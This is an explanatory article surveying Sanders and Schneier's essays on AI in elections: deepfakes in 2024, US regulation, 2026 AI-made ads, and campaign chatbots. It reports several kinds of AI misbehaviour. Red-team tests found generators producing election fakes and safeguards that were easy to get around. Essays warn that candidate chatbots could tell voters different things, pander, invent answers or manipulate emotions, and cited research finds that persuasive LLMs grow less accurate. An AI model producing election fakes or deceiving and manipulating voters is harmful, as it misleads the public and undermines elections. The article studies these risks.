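# Nathan E. Sanders on AI in election campaigns and the 2024 elections

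## Who Sanders and Schneier are and what they have argued since 2023

Nathan E. Sanders is a data scientist who writes about how artificial intelligence affects democratic politics, nearly always with the security technologist Bruce Schneier. Since April 2023 they have published essays on AI in election campaigns, mostly in general magazines and newspapers, and they published a book, *Rewiring Democracy*, in October 2025. They argue that faked recordings and images did not decide the 2024 elections, that campaigns were adopting AI for much ordinary work that voters seldom see, and that the United States has few rules for either use.

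### The two authors

Sanders began his career in astrophysics. In a 2026 podcast interview, Democracy Works' *How AI is changing democracy*, he described moving into machine learning and statistics for environmental science and public health, and then to what he called his passion, giving people (particularly vulnerable communities) more influence over the laws that affect them. He was a fellow in 2020–2021 at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, and remains an affiliate. He has also helped build data science teams for companies such as Legendary Pictures and WarnerMedia.

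As a fellow, Sanders helped create the Massachusetts Platform for Legislative Engagement (MAPLE), a free website where anyone can read and submit testimony about bills before the state legislature. NuLawLab, which has incubated the project since 2022, credits the idea to Matt Victor and Sanders. The site lets users publish their testimony, helps them find the right legislators, prepares the email and offers AI summaries of bills. Like MAPLE, much of what Sanders and Schneier later recommended to candidates is meant to carry citizens' views to politicians, whereas most campaign software carries politicians' messages to citizens.

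Schneier has written 14 books and lectures in public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School. His background is in computer security, where he studied how systems fail and how people manipulate them. On Democracy Works, he described democracy as an information system that turns individual preferences into a group decision. On that view, AI could help or corrupt any step: what voters know, how they express their preferences, and how the system combines those preferences.

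Sanders and Schneier co-wrote nearly all their work on campaigns, so the views in it belong to both, though each speaks for himself in interviews. Schneier's list of his essays on elections includes a few exceptions. For example, he wrote an essay on India's 2024 election with Vandinika Shukla, and an essay on polling from the same month has Aaron Berger and Eric Gong as additional co-authors.

### Four terms

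Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on large amounts of text that can write and hold a conversation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video that makes a real person appear to say or do something they did not. A phone call in a politician's cloned voice is one example.

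Microtargeting, which predates generative AI, means sending different political messages to small groups or individuals based on data about them. For example, one household might get a message about a clinic while the house next door gets one about property tax. Before generative AI, someone had to write each version, which limited the number of versions, but an LLM can write a new one for every recipient.

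Sanders and Schneier use "AI" more loosely than most people who worry about elections do. In *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (2024), an article drawing on an interview with both, Schneier called it a broad basket of technologies that largely mimic human thought, and he included programs that play chess or predict the weather. When they write that AI was everywhere in 2024, they are counting machine translation and the writing aids in office software along with chatbots and fakes, which makes the claim easier to support than it would be under a narrower definition.

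### The elections of 2024 and the fears before them

An unusual number of countries voted in 2024. The United Nations Development Programme, in *A ‘super year’ for elections* (2024), counted 3.7 billion people in 72 countries who would be able to vote, about half the world's population. Sanders and Schneier use the same figure for eligible voters. Far fewer people voted. Asplund, Bicu and colleagues (2025), in *Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections*, counted 1.6 billion people who cast ballots in 74 national elections across 62 countries.

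These were also the first big elections since generative AI had become cheap and easy to use, and many people expected a disaster. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and emeritus professor at the University of Washington, told the Associated Press in December 2023 that he expected "a tsunami of misinformation," though he could not prove it and hoped to be wrong. In the story, which Fortune carried, he imagined fake footage of President Biden being rushed to a hospital, of bank runs, and of bombings that never happened. The New Republic collected similar forecasts. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said in June 2023 that the elections would be "a mess," and the writer Yuval Noah Harari had warned of a "political earthquake."

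Two observations supported these forecasts: convincing fakes could now be made in seconds with a few clicks, and the large platforms were relaxing their defenses. The Associated Press cited a count by the advocacy group Free Press, which found that X, Meta and YouTube had together dropped 17 policies against hate and misinformation. Both observations concern the supply of fakes, whereas the later argument was mainly about whether voters who saw a fake would vote differently. Some commentators doubted the forecasts before the American vote, including CNAS's September commentary *AI’s impact on elections is being overblown* (2024).

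Americans were more pessimistic than optimistic about AI's use in the 2024 presidential campaign. Pew Research Center's *Americans in both parties are concerned over the impact of AI* (2024) reports a survey of 9,720 adults in late August and early September of that year. It found that 39 percent expected people to use AI mostly for bad purposes in the campaign and 5 percent mostly for good ones. Sanders and Schneier quote this ratio of nearly eight to one, which leaves out the 27 percent who expected good and bad uses in about equal measure. Including them, roughly a third of Americans expected at least as much good use as bad. But 57 percent were extremely or very concerned that someone would use AI to spread fake or misleading information about the candidates, and Republicans and Democrats hardly differed on this. Age made more of a difference, with 68 percent of those 65 and older highly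 concerned about AI's influence on the election, compared with 48 percent of those under 30.

### The main texts

Sanders and Schneier wrote the following together, and the dates matter, because their emphasis moved.

- April 28, 2023, The Atlantic. In *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot* (2023) they predicted that candidates would use chatbots to converse with voters in numbers no human staff could reach, and they asked for disclosure whenever a machine was doing the talking.
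- September 2024, The Atlantic. *AI Could Still Wreck the Presidential Election* (2024) is their complaint that Congress, the Federal Election Commission (FEC, which oversees campaign finance) and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, which oversees broadcasting and telephone calls) had left AI in political advertising largely without rules before the vote.
- December 4, 2024, The Conversation. With *The Apocalypse That Wasn’t* (2024) they took stock of the year and concluded that AI had been in wide use while the feared collapse of truth had not come.
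- October 4, 2025, Time. In *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) they expected one party, probably the Republicans, to make far more use of AI than the other.
- October 10, 2025, The American Prospect. *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025), as Schneier titled the essay on his blog, is their survey of what campaigners, organizers and ordinary citizens each do with the technology.
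- October 21, 2025, MIT Press. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) they extended the argument from campaigns to legislatures, courts and government agencies.
- November 11, 2025, The Fulcrum. For *Who Will Be the First American Candidate to Harness AI?* (2025) they looked for someone who had done with AI what Barack Obama did with social media in 2008, and found nobody in the United States.

Three essays in The Guardian followed in 2026. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (March) discussed AI as an issue for voters. *How Candidates Could Use AI for Good* (August) discussed AI as a way to hear from voters, and *How American Political Campaigns Are Using AI* (September) covered what campaigns spend on AI.

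Sanders and Schneier were sometimes more worried about fakes than the title of their December 2024 essay suggests. Ten weeks earlier, they had urged Congress to act against "the coming tide of election disinformation," although they also wrote that it was unclear what damage AI itself might do. By October 2025, the widespread fear of manipulation in 2024 seemed "rather quaint" to them, since the president was by then posting AI-generated pictures of himself as pope on official accounts. Their view of the rules changed much less, and from the first essay to the last they wanted more disclosure and doubted that Congress would require it.

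### A tool in many hands

Sanders and Schneier argue that people have been too preoccupied with fakes. Schneier said in the 2024 interview that deepfakes do not seem to have been decisive in any election the two know of. They also argue that while people watched for fakes, campaigns were using AI to translate speeches, draft messages, write fundraising appeals, interpret polls and plan canvassing, and almost nobody was discussing whether they should or on what terms. Sanders and Schneier call themselves "realists" on this subject. They consider disinformation a serious danger but think it is a small part of what AI does in politics.

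Sanders and Schneier generally argue that the same technology has very different effects depending on who uses it. *AI and the Future of American Politics* makes this argument most fully. Professional campaigners want efficiency, and for them AI continues decades of computerization. Organizers, such as labor unions, use it to answer members' questions or rehearse recruitment conversations. Citizens use it for all sorts of purposes. About ten million Americans have used the chatbot Resistbot to help write to their elected officials. In Ghana's 2024 presidential election, civic groups used an AI tool to detect false claims on social media. Conservative activists in Georgia and Florida used a program named EagleAI to challenge voter registrations in bulk, though its maker later denied that it uses AI. Sanders and Schneier concede that automated registration checks might be useful to a nonpartisan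 election office with good data, but when partisans run the program, it multiplies challenges. In that essay, they were most alarmed by the prospect of a government using AI to watch and punish political speech, more than by bulk challenges or deepfakes.

Sanders and Schneier reject the familiar view that technology is neutral and only its users are good or bad. "AI is not neutral," they write in the same essay. On Democracy Works, Schneier said that calling AI a tool is not enough, because when something becomes easier, cheaper or faster, people do more of it, and the thing itself can change. Propaganda is ancient, for example, but until recently a random person could not make a convincing fake video within hours of an invasion. Sanders, in the same conversation, called AI a "power amplifying technology." In Time, the two compared AI to fire, which political actors can harness, rather than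 to a natural disaster that rains deepfakes on a sheltering electorate. The comparison implies that parties and candidates are responsible for how they use AI, and also that the technology has properties of its own.

The main concern of *Rewiring Democracy* is whose power AI amplifies, and it has separate chapters on talking to voters, polling, organizing, fundraising and being a politician. In *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, a summary of the book, Schneier and Sanders describe two opposing tendencies. Automation helps people already in power, because a leader can change an AI system's instructions far more easily than a large staff's habits. It also helps outsiders, because a local candidate without money can now do work that once took a well-funded campaign. Schneier and Sanders do not claim to know which tendency will win. They recommend reforming the AI industry, resisting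 harmful uses, using AI responsibly where it helps, and renovating the parts of democracy that it puts under strain. For campaigns, the parts to renovate include advertising rules written without deepfakes in mind.

One risk they describe in the book is a politics of piecemeal pandering. In *Will AI break democracy or fix it?*, an excerpt from the book, Schneier and Sanders imagine voters who get their news from feeds that AI composes for each of them. An elegant speech on general policy would reach few of these feeds, but a narrow promise, such as a tax cut for some or a park for others, would reach the people it concerns. A candidate who made enough of these promises could appear in almost everyone's feed. This could happen even if every message were authentic and every promise sincere, so a ban on deepfakes would not prevent it.

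They also argue that campaigns will go on adopting AI whether or not it works well. In *The Apocalypse That Wasn't* they say that for AI to be adopted, only one party, campaign, outside group or individual has to see an advantage in automation. Nobody else has to agree, and the software need not be better than a person. This seems plausible in a business where, as they say, consultants are cagey about what works. But it is also harder to check their position when much of the use they describe happens inside campaigns, largely in secret. In October 2025 Sanders and Schneier cited Donald Trump's 2016 campaign as a precedent. It made a show of ignoring data, and the public learned only afterwards how heavily it had relied on digital advertising and on voters' social media data, which it exploited with the firm Cambridge Analytica. They warned that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms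 might not come to light until 2027 or later.

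## Deepfakes in 2024 and the rules the authors wanted

Sanders and Schneier judge the danger of AI fakes from a few cases, most of them American. They argue for rules in a September 2024 essay and look back on the election in a December one, using partly different cases in each.

### The cases

The earliest American example was an ad the Republican National Committee released in 2023, labeled as an "AI-generated look" at the country's future if voters re-elected Joe Biden. It showed AI images of ruined cities and chaos at the border. Sanders and Schneier cite the ad as evidence that AI has undermined people's ability to trust what they see. It is a poor example of that, because it was openly labeled, roughly as a disclosure law would require.

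A better example is the fake Biden robocall of January 2024, in which a clone of Biden's voice urged New Hampshire voters not to vote in the Democratic primary. A New Orleans street magician made the audio, which he said took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to Poynter (2024). At the end of 2024, Steve Kramer, the political consultant who hired him, faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer in June 2025. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate, and Sanders and Schneier concluded that the call did not appear to have made much difference.

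Their main foreign case is from Slovakia. Days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. His party came second. People who worry about deepfakes often cite this election because the recording spread so close to the vote, but the timing doesn't prove that it caused the loss. In *The Apocalypse That Wasn't*, Sanders and Schneier say that similar incidents happened many times in 2024, and that it is unclear whether any of them had a real effect.

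They say much the same about the AI-made images of hurricane damage that circulated that autumn, the many fake celebrity endorsements, and deepfakes that played on candidates' known weaknesses. Schneier, speaking alone to Poynter, said that AI did not drive either of two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, one about federal relief after Hurricanes Helene and Milton and the other about Haitian immigrants eating pets in Springfield, Ohio. Donald Trump and his running mate, JD Vance, made the pet claim, and the AI images of animal abuse came afterwards.

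Foreign governments used AI too. In the summer of 2024, the Justice Department acted against a Russian network of automated accounts that used AI to pose as Americans online, and OpenAI shut down an Iranian operation that was writing fake comments with ChatGPT. Sanders and Schneier mention Iran in both essays, in September as an example of the threat and in December as an example of AI helping defenders, because OpenAI had used its own models to disrupt an operation. The Foreign Malign Influence Center, the U.S. intelligence office that assesses such campaigns, said in late September that AI had not "revolutionized" them. One of the best-known Russian efforts that year, a video of a woman who falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had injured her in a hit-and-run, was staged without AI.

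Iranian operatives have since tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, a more ambitious effort that OpenAI reported stopping in October 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes the Clemson researcher Darren Linvill, who said the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish it.

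### September and December

A reader could accept everything in both 2024 essays, although their titles contradict each other. *AI Could Still Wreck the Presidential Election* is mostly about agencies and bills. Near the end, Sanders and Schneier write that deceptive videos harm democracy whether AI or "actors on a soundstage" make them, so their case for regulation does not depend on AI swinging an election, or even on deceivers using it. The December essay is about what fakes did and hardly covers the law.

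The September subtitle warned that the regulators' hands-off approach might have severe consequences. The regulators kept to that approach and no severe consequences were visible, but Sanders and Schneier did not return to the warning in December. Other people's precautions may explain why no such consequences were seen. Daniel Schiff, who studies technology policy at Purdue University, told Poynter that deepfake detection, public-awareness campaigns and outright bans had all mattered. Sanders and Schneier think AI companies' own prohibitions on political use did not matter much, because the companies enforced them poorly.

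Their December verdict also has less evidence behind it than its title suggests. They write that the fakes "didn't appear to" or "didn't seem to" matter, which means they looked at the results and saw nothing that needed a fake to explain it. To measure the robocall's effect, a researcher could compare turnout among voters who received it with turnout among similar voters who did not, but Sanders and Schneier cite no such comparison. If the call kept one Biden supporter in a hundred at home, nobody would have noticed in a primary that he won by a wide margin, but the same loss could decide a close Senate race. Their evidence shows that no known fake obviously decided an election, but not that fakes had no effect.

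It also concerns only votes, and Schiff thought that deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan animosity and cementing false impressions of candidates. Several politicians also dismissed real material as fake. Trump falsely said that a montage of his gaffes and a crowd of Harris supporters were AI-generated. Mark Robinson, then North Carolina's lieutenant governor, blamed AI after CNN reported on offensive comments he had made on a pornography forum. Anyone can use this excuse once voters know that convincing fakes are possible.

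### Two reviews that mostly agree with them

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, studied the cases more systematically in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in December 2024. They took every case in Wired's database of AI use in that year's elections and asked what the AI was for and what it would have cost to make something similar without it. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. The deceptive half would have been cheap to produce by older means, such as editing a real clip or hiring an impersonator. They concluded that misinformation depends more on people's demand for it than on the supply, so better tools for making it change less than one would expect. The database holds only what journalists noticed, so a fake that circulated in private chats would probably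 be missing from it. Their comparison of costs is also little evidence of how many voters believed the fakes.

A separate database, which Schiff built with Kaylyn Schiff and Christina Walker, gives similar results. Satire was the most common purpose of the political deepfakes in it, followed by damage to someone's reputation and then entertainment. A study co-written by Herbert Chang of Dartmouth College found that AI-generated images spread less than traditional memes. Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation that its fact-checkers rated in 2024. Meta reported this figure about its own platforms, and it excludes anything the fact-checkers did not review.

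In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed existing political science research on persuading voters and argued that it gave little reason to expect AI to be good at it. People come to an election with party loyalties, often formed early in life, and with identities and interests that a new message rarely shifts. Most messages never reach their intended audience because people already have too much competing for their attention. Voters also choose whom to trust, so a clip from an unknown account is at a disadvantage even when its image quality is better.

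The experiments they cite tested ordinary campaigning and found little or no effect. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in American general elections and added nine of their own. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. A later experiment delivered an eight-month social media advertising campaign to two million persuadable voters and found small effects on turnout, much smaller than commentators tend to assume. In another, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and detected no change in turnout, polarization or how favorably people saw the candidates.

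This is a better argument than the December essay's, since it gives a reason why fakes should have had little effect and does not depend on having spotted every fake. But an average effect of zero in general elections is weaker evidence about primaries, where party loyalty cannot guide the choice and where the Biden robocall was aimed. An ad that asks people to like a candidate is also different from a recording that seems to catch the candidate committing a crime, or from a false notice about when the polls close. Simon and Altay say they were skeptical before 2024 and so were not surprised by the result, and they doubt that later elections will be very different. They think the attention on AI distracts from older problems such as voter disenfranchisement, the intimidation of election officials, and lies told by politicians themselves.

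### The case for more alarm

Other researchers thought luck had prevented worse harm in 2024. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, said in late 2025 that anyone who thought the danger had passed "needs to wake up." Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) included her statement and a recent example from Utah, where the lieutenant governor had warned voters about an AI-made image of fake election results posted before the polls closed. Persuasion research is of little help with such an image, because the image can do harm without changing anyone's mind about a candidate.

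Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tested whether popular AI products would help someone make false election content. When given common falsehoods about rigged machines and mass voter fraud, all six chatbots tested consistently declined to endorse them, though they made some factual slips. The results for images, audio and video were much worse. Every tool tested produced convincing fakes, including a picture of a person stuffing a drop box with mail ballots, a forged federal memo about millions of ineligible voters, and an invented raid on a voter registration drive. Most of the chatbots then failed to recognize the fakes as AI-made, even those they had generated themselves. In *The Second AI Election*, an article for the law and policy site Just Security, Norden and Harris (2026) likewise concluded from tests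 of six popular models that people could easily get around their election safeguards.

The Brennan Center's tests show that fakes are easy to make. Sanders and Schneier accept this, and wrote in December 2024 that anyone could now generate convincing fakes and that this ability was here to stay. Kapoor and Narayanan accept it too, but reply that fakes were already cheap to make. A fake that demonstrably changed votes or kept people from voting would count against the views of all four writers, but the tests were not designed to look for one.

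### Who could have made rules

Sanders and Schneier blame Congress for most of the legal gap. In the September essay, they explain that it has never clearly made any agency responsible for keeping political ads truthful. The Federal Trade Commission polices truth in advertising, but political ads are largely exempt. The FEC has lost powers to a series of Supreme Court rulings, and its commissioners often deadlock. The FCC has clearer authority, but only over broadcasts, robocalls and text messages. That covered the Biden call, and in February 2024 the FCC ruled unanimously that a 30-year-old law on robocalls already made cloned voices in such calls illegal. It would have had no authority over the same voice in a video on a social network.

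In July 2024 the FCC proposed that political ads on television and radio disclose any use of AI. A Republican commissioner alleged that the Democratic National Committee was behind the idea and said the job belonged to the FEC. In August the FEC announced that it would not write rules on deepfakes of candidates, because it lacked the legal authority and the technical expertise. In September it compromised and said it would enforce its existing rules against fraudulent misrepresentation regardless of the technology used. At least one FEC commissioner cited the bills then before Congress as a reason to wait.

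Sanders and Schneier thought three of those bills worthwhile:

- The AI Transparency in Elections Act would have told the FEC to require disclosure in political ads whose images, audio or video came substantially from AI.
- The Honest Ads Act would have put digital advertising clearly under the FEC. It had been stuck for years, reportedly because the technology industry opposed it.
- The Protect Elections From Deceptive AI Act would have banned materially deceptive AI content from federal elections.

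The last of these conflicts most directly with the First Amendment, which, as Sanders and Schneier concede, generally permits lying in political ads. A legislature that bans a false video has to explain why it can, when the same falsehood in a speech is protected. The public seems to have fewer doubts about bans. In a 2023 poll, more than half of Americans wanted the federal government to outlaw all AI-generated content in political ads, and in a 2024 survey about half would have barred candidates from office, or removed them, for intentionally manipulating audio, images or video. Sanders and Schneier do not go that far. They point out that people may accept a candidate retouching his own photo but object when he makes his opponent look worse, so a single rule for "AI" would restrict too much.

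They expect little from voluntary measures. Companies add watermarks to identify AI-made images, but people can easily get around them. A public that has learned to look for watermarks may also assume that any image without one is real. The authors think large technology companies keep their pledges only while it suits the business. Facebook briefly banned political ads, but by 2024 it was accepting ads that baselessly denied the outcome of the 2020 election.

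The Brennan Center's later tests give them some support. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) reran the spring tests on six image generators in October 2026 and found real safety improvements at only one company. Google's Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. But ChatGPT, which had occasionally made realistic fakes when asked for scenes of election fraud, now responded with cartoons, although no federal law had required OpenAI to make the change.

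### What became of the rules

Congress did not act. In *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in late October 2026 that AI in politics was still unregulated at the federal level. The states did much more. Sanders and Schneier counted 19 with laws on election deepfakes in September 2024. By 2026, the advocacy group Public Citizen counted 28 (The Express Tribune, 2026), and the National Conference of State Legislatures counted at least 29 (FiftyPlusOne, *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 2026). Most of these laws require disclosure rather than banning deepfakes.

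Courts have ruled against the stricter kind of law. California passed its first law on election deepfakes in 2019 and added several more in September 2024. Within weeks, a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of one of them as too broad a restriction on speech. In August 2025 he struck down that law and another that required large platforms to remove or label election deepfakes. He found that the platform law conflicted with the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Sanders and Schneier had warned that civil-liberties groups would bring First Amendment challenges to the federal bills. The rulings suggest that a national ban on deceptive AI content would be very hard to defend in court, but a narrow disclosure rule might survive.

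The Texas law has a different weakness. It makes political deepfakes a crime only in the 30 days before an election. In the spring of 2026, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six videos with AI-generated content mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, and PolitiFact noted that the election was still months away.

### AI-made ads in 2026

Talarico's opponent, the Republican Ken Paxton, went further. One of his ads showed an AI-generated Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Such ads were rare in 2024, when the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of campaign spending on AI-made ads. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that by October 11 the project had found more than $137 million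 of such spending for the 2026 midterms, spread over 220 videos. A month later, Deck (2026) reported a higher total from Poynter in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

Spending on AI-made ads also rose steeply within the year. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put it at $19.7 million in late May, about 1 percent of what had by then been spent on ads for Congress and governor. By early September it was just under $80 million. All these figures are minimums. According to Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), the researchers find AI-made ads by following news reports, searching for ads with an AI disclaimer and watching for telltale visuals, so they miss ads whose use of AI is undisclosed and well hidden.

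More than 70 percent of the 220 videos carried no notice that they contained AI. Disclaimers help the researchers find AI-made ads, so the share without one is probably higher among all such ads. Not all of the unlabeled videos are deceptive, since some used AI only to replace stock footage of, say, a handshake, but voters cannot tell from a missing label which kind they are watching. Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, attribute much of the missing disclosure to the patchwork of state laws.

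Republican campaigns and groups accounted for 81 percent of the ads and 88 percent of the spending in the October count. Sanders and Schneier had expected such a lead. Republicans did badly in the elections, which one might not expect if the ads had been powerful. Talarico, among the most deepfaked candidates in the country, won his race in Texas. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology.

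The headline is stronger than this kind of evidence supports. Without the crayon ad, Talarico might have won by more, or by less if the ad annoyed people enough to help him. A bad year for a whole party can also hide the effect of any one kind of ad. In 2024, it was possible to say that deepfakes had not mattered because campaigns had barely tried them. Campaigns used them more widely in 2026, so that explanation no longer works. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, worries more about effects that election results do not show. He told Rogelberg that candidates may spend their time denying things they never said, and that voters may give up on facts: "I'm not going to believe anything."

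## Chatbots, candidate avatars and personalized persuasion

In *Just Wait Until Trump Is a Chatbot*, their first essay on campaigns, Sanders and Schneier expected AI to change campaigning most where voters could reply, which they cannot do with an ad. They forecast that chatbots would text people to urge them to vote in 2024, and that deepfaked avatars of candidates might also appear. They compared this to a whistle-stop tour with a stop in every living room.

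### Why a campaign would want a chatbot

Sanders and Schneier consider time a campaign's most valuable resource, and they called chatbot technology "a printing press for time." Candidates spend much of their money buying time through television slots and staff. Voters are busy, and a staffer might have to knock on 50 doors over two hours to find one willing to talk. If the staffer earns $15 an hour, finding that voter costs $30. In April 2023, OpenAI charged pennies to process about 800 words with GPT-4, then its newest model. At five cents per 800 words, a chatbot could process 8,000 words for 50 cents.

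The comparison is unfair to the staffer, who spends almost all of the two hours looking for someone to talk to, while the chatbot's price covers only the talking. A campaign that texts voters also has to find people who will respond. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group called Defend Our Courts used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), which is about one in a hundred, or half the staffer's rate. Texts are cheap, so the chatbot probably still costs less, but the saving is much smaller than the price of the talking alone suggests. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that, including the cost of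 reaching people, LLMs persuade a voter for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

Sanders and Schneier also thought voters might benefit. Many people take their positions from their party, and talking those positions through can change them or make them less polarized. It is hard to find someone informed and even-tempered to talk to, and they thought the role was almost custom-designed for an LLM. A candidate's chatbot could also explain what a national policy would mean in the voter's town.

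Later research supports the hope that chatbots can inform people. Ash, Galletta and Opocher found in *BallotBot* that a chatbot improved voters' knowledge of ballot measures. Macdonald (2026) reported for the University of Toronto that Semra Sevi and colleagues found large gains in knowledge when nearly 2,900 unaffiliated voters under 35 tried a chatbot that compares parties' positions. But neither chatbot represented a candidate, and a campaign would have a reason to make its chatbot leave things out.

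The same essay warns that a chatbot could describe the candidate's views differently to each voter, as demagogues have always done. LLMs' tendency to please their users makes this more likely. A chatbot could also invent answers. GPT-4 seemed fairly good at guessing users' traits, such as whether someone was depressed, so a chatbot might learn to play on emotions. Three years later, Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win runs texting for progressive groups, told NPR that people can lead chatbots into saying "some pretty horrific things," which is worse when the chatbot speaks as the candidate. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warned of promises that the campaign may not endorse.

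### Safeguards

Besides making campaigns disclose their automated agents, Sanders and Schneier wanted a public, anonymized log of chatbot conversations, so that anyone could check whether a candidate's chatbot was telling different people different things. If campaigns refused to publish transcripts, voters could donate their own; people had already shared nearly 200,000 chatbot transcripts in one online database. Sanders and Schneier also wanted the ad libraries that Meta and Google publish to show every version of an ad that users saw. They asked for national privacy protections and a right to opt out of targeted advertising. They pointed to the European Parliament, which had just voted that in the two months before an election, political ads could be targeted using only basic information such as language and general location.

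Only disclosure requirements have advanced much in the United States, and only in some states. By July 2026, North Dakota and California required campaigns to tell people in the first message if they were talking to a virtual assistant, according to *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026). New Jersey was considering a related rule.

Campaigns have a good reason not to volunteer that they are using a chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of a campaign contact, varying whether a person or a chatbot would make it and whether the aim was to inform or persuade. In both countries people found the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and they thought less of the organization behind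 it. Participants only imagined the conversation, and people who actually have one might mind less. But a campaign that expects these reactions probably won't disclose its chatbot unless the law requires it to, which supports the case for mandatory disclosure.

### The candidates who tried it

Candidates used chatbots and avatars in 2024, as Sanders and Schneier had predicted, but it is hard to tell whether any of them gained votes that way. Asa Hutchinson, Dean Phillips and Francis Suarez, all long shots for a presidential nomination, released chatbots of themselves, and none won a state. They would almost certainly have lost anyway, so their defeats are no evidence that the chatbots failed. Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, used a conversational AI phone caller named Ashley. This was closer to the forecast because the system called voters. Daniels lost her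 primary, but that also tells us little about how well Ashley worked.

Jason Palmer is the only American candidate discussed here who won a contest. He beat Joe Biden in American Samoa's Democratic caucus in March 2024, and *The Apocalypse That Wasn't* credits this "at least partly" to his AI-generated emails, texts, audio and video. The vote was 51 to 40, so Biden would have won if six of Palmer's voters had chosen him instead. AI could easily have made that much difference, but so could a few phone calls, and nobody knows how many of the 51 would have voted for Palmer without the messages. In *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Sanders and Schneier mention Palmer while arguing that AI is most helpful to candidates challenging safe incumbents, partly because using it gets them into the headlines. That publicity should shrink as AI becomes ordinary.

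After the government imprisoned Pakistan's former prime minister Imran Khan, he used an AI clone of his voice to deliver speeches, which clearly did something his staff could not. Candidates backed by his party went on to win more seats than any other group, but Khan already had a huge following before he used the clone. The speeches were also one-way, so they do not test the prediction about conversation. In 2024 and 2025, candidates in Virginia used avatars to stand in for opponents who had refused to debate them, but those avatars do not test the prediction either.

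The campaign that best matched the 2023 essay was Takahiro Anno's run for governor of Tokyo in 2024. Anno, an unknown independent, had an AI avatar answer voters' questions in a nonstop 17-day livestream on YouTube. It answered 8,600 questions, or about one every three minutes, and Anno finished fifth in a record field of 56. Sanders and Schneier suggested that this was perhaps the most effective use of the technology that year. It may have been, but many candidates in a field that large have little support, and a 17-day avatar livestream also attracts publicity. Some viewers may have voted for Anno because they liked the idea, without ever asking the avatar a question.

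### What conversation does in experiments

Experiments can separate cause from coincidence because researchers decide at random who talks to the AI. In 2023, Sanders and Schneier described one such experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was instructed to favor one side. Afterwards, 45 percent of those whose assistant favored social media said it was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who wrote alone.

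Sanders and Schneier called the assistant a chatbot and said its users were "far more likely" to share its view. Both descriptions are too strong. The assistant completed sentences but did not hold conversations, and its effect on opinions was small by the usual statistical standard. The researchers had also picked a topic on which few people have entrenched views. Most participants thought the slanted suggestions were balanced and reasonable. The study is better evidence for that danger, which chatbot disclosure would not address.

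Much better evidence on conversation came in 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 LLMs about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and one version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points. In two of the experiments, some people instead read a 200-word message written by an LLM. Conversation moved opinions about 3 to 3.6 points more than the message did, or 41 to 52 percent more. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found no clear advantage for interaction in two American studies. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, though the British experiments were far larger.

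The LLMs persuaded people mainly by giving them many facts, or claims that looked like facts. LLMs instructed to supply information were more persuasive than those instructed to tell stories or appeal to people's values. But the methods that made LLMs more persuasive also made them less accurate.

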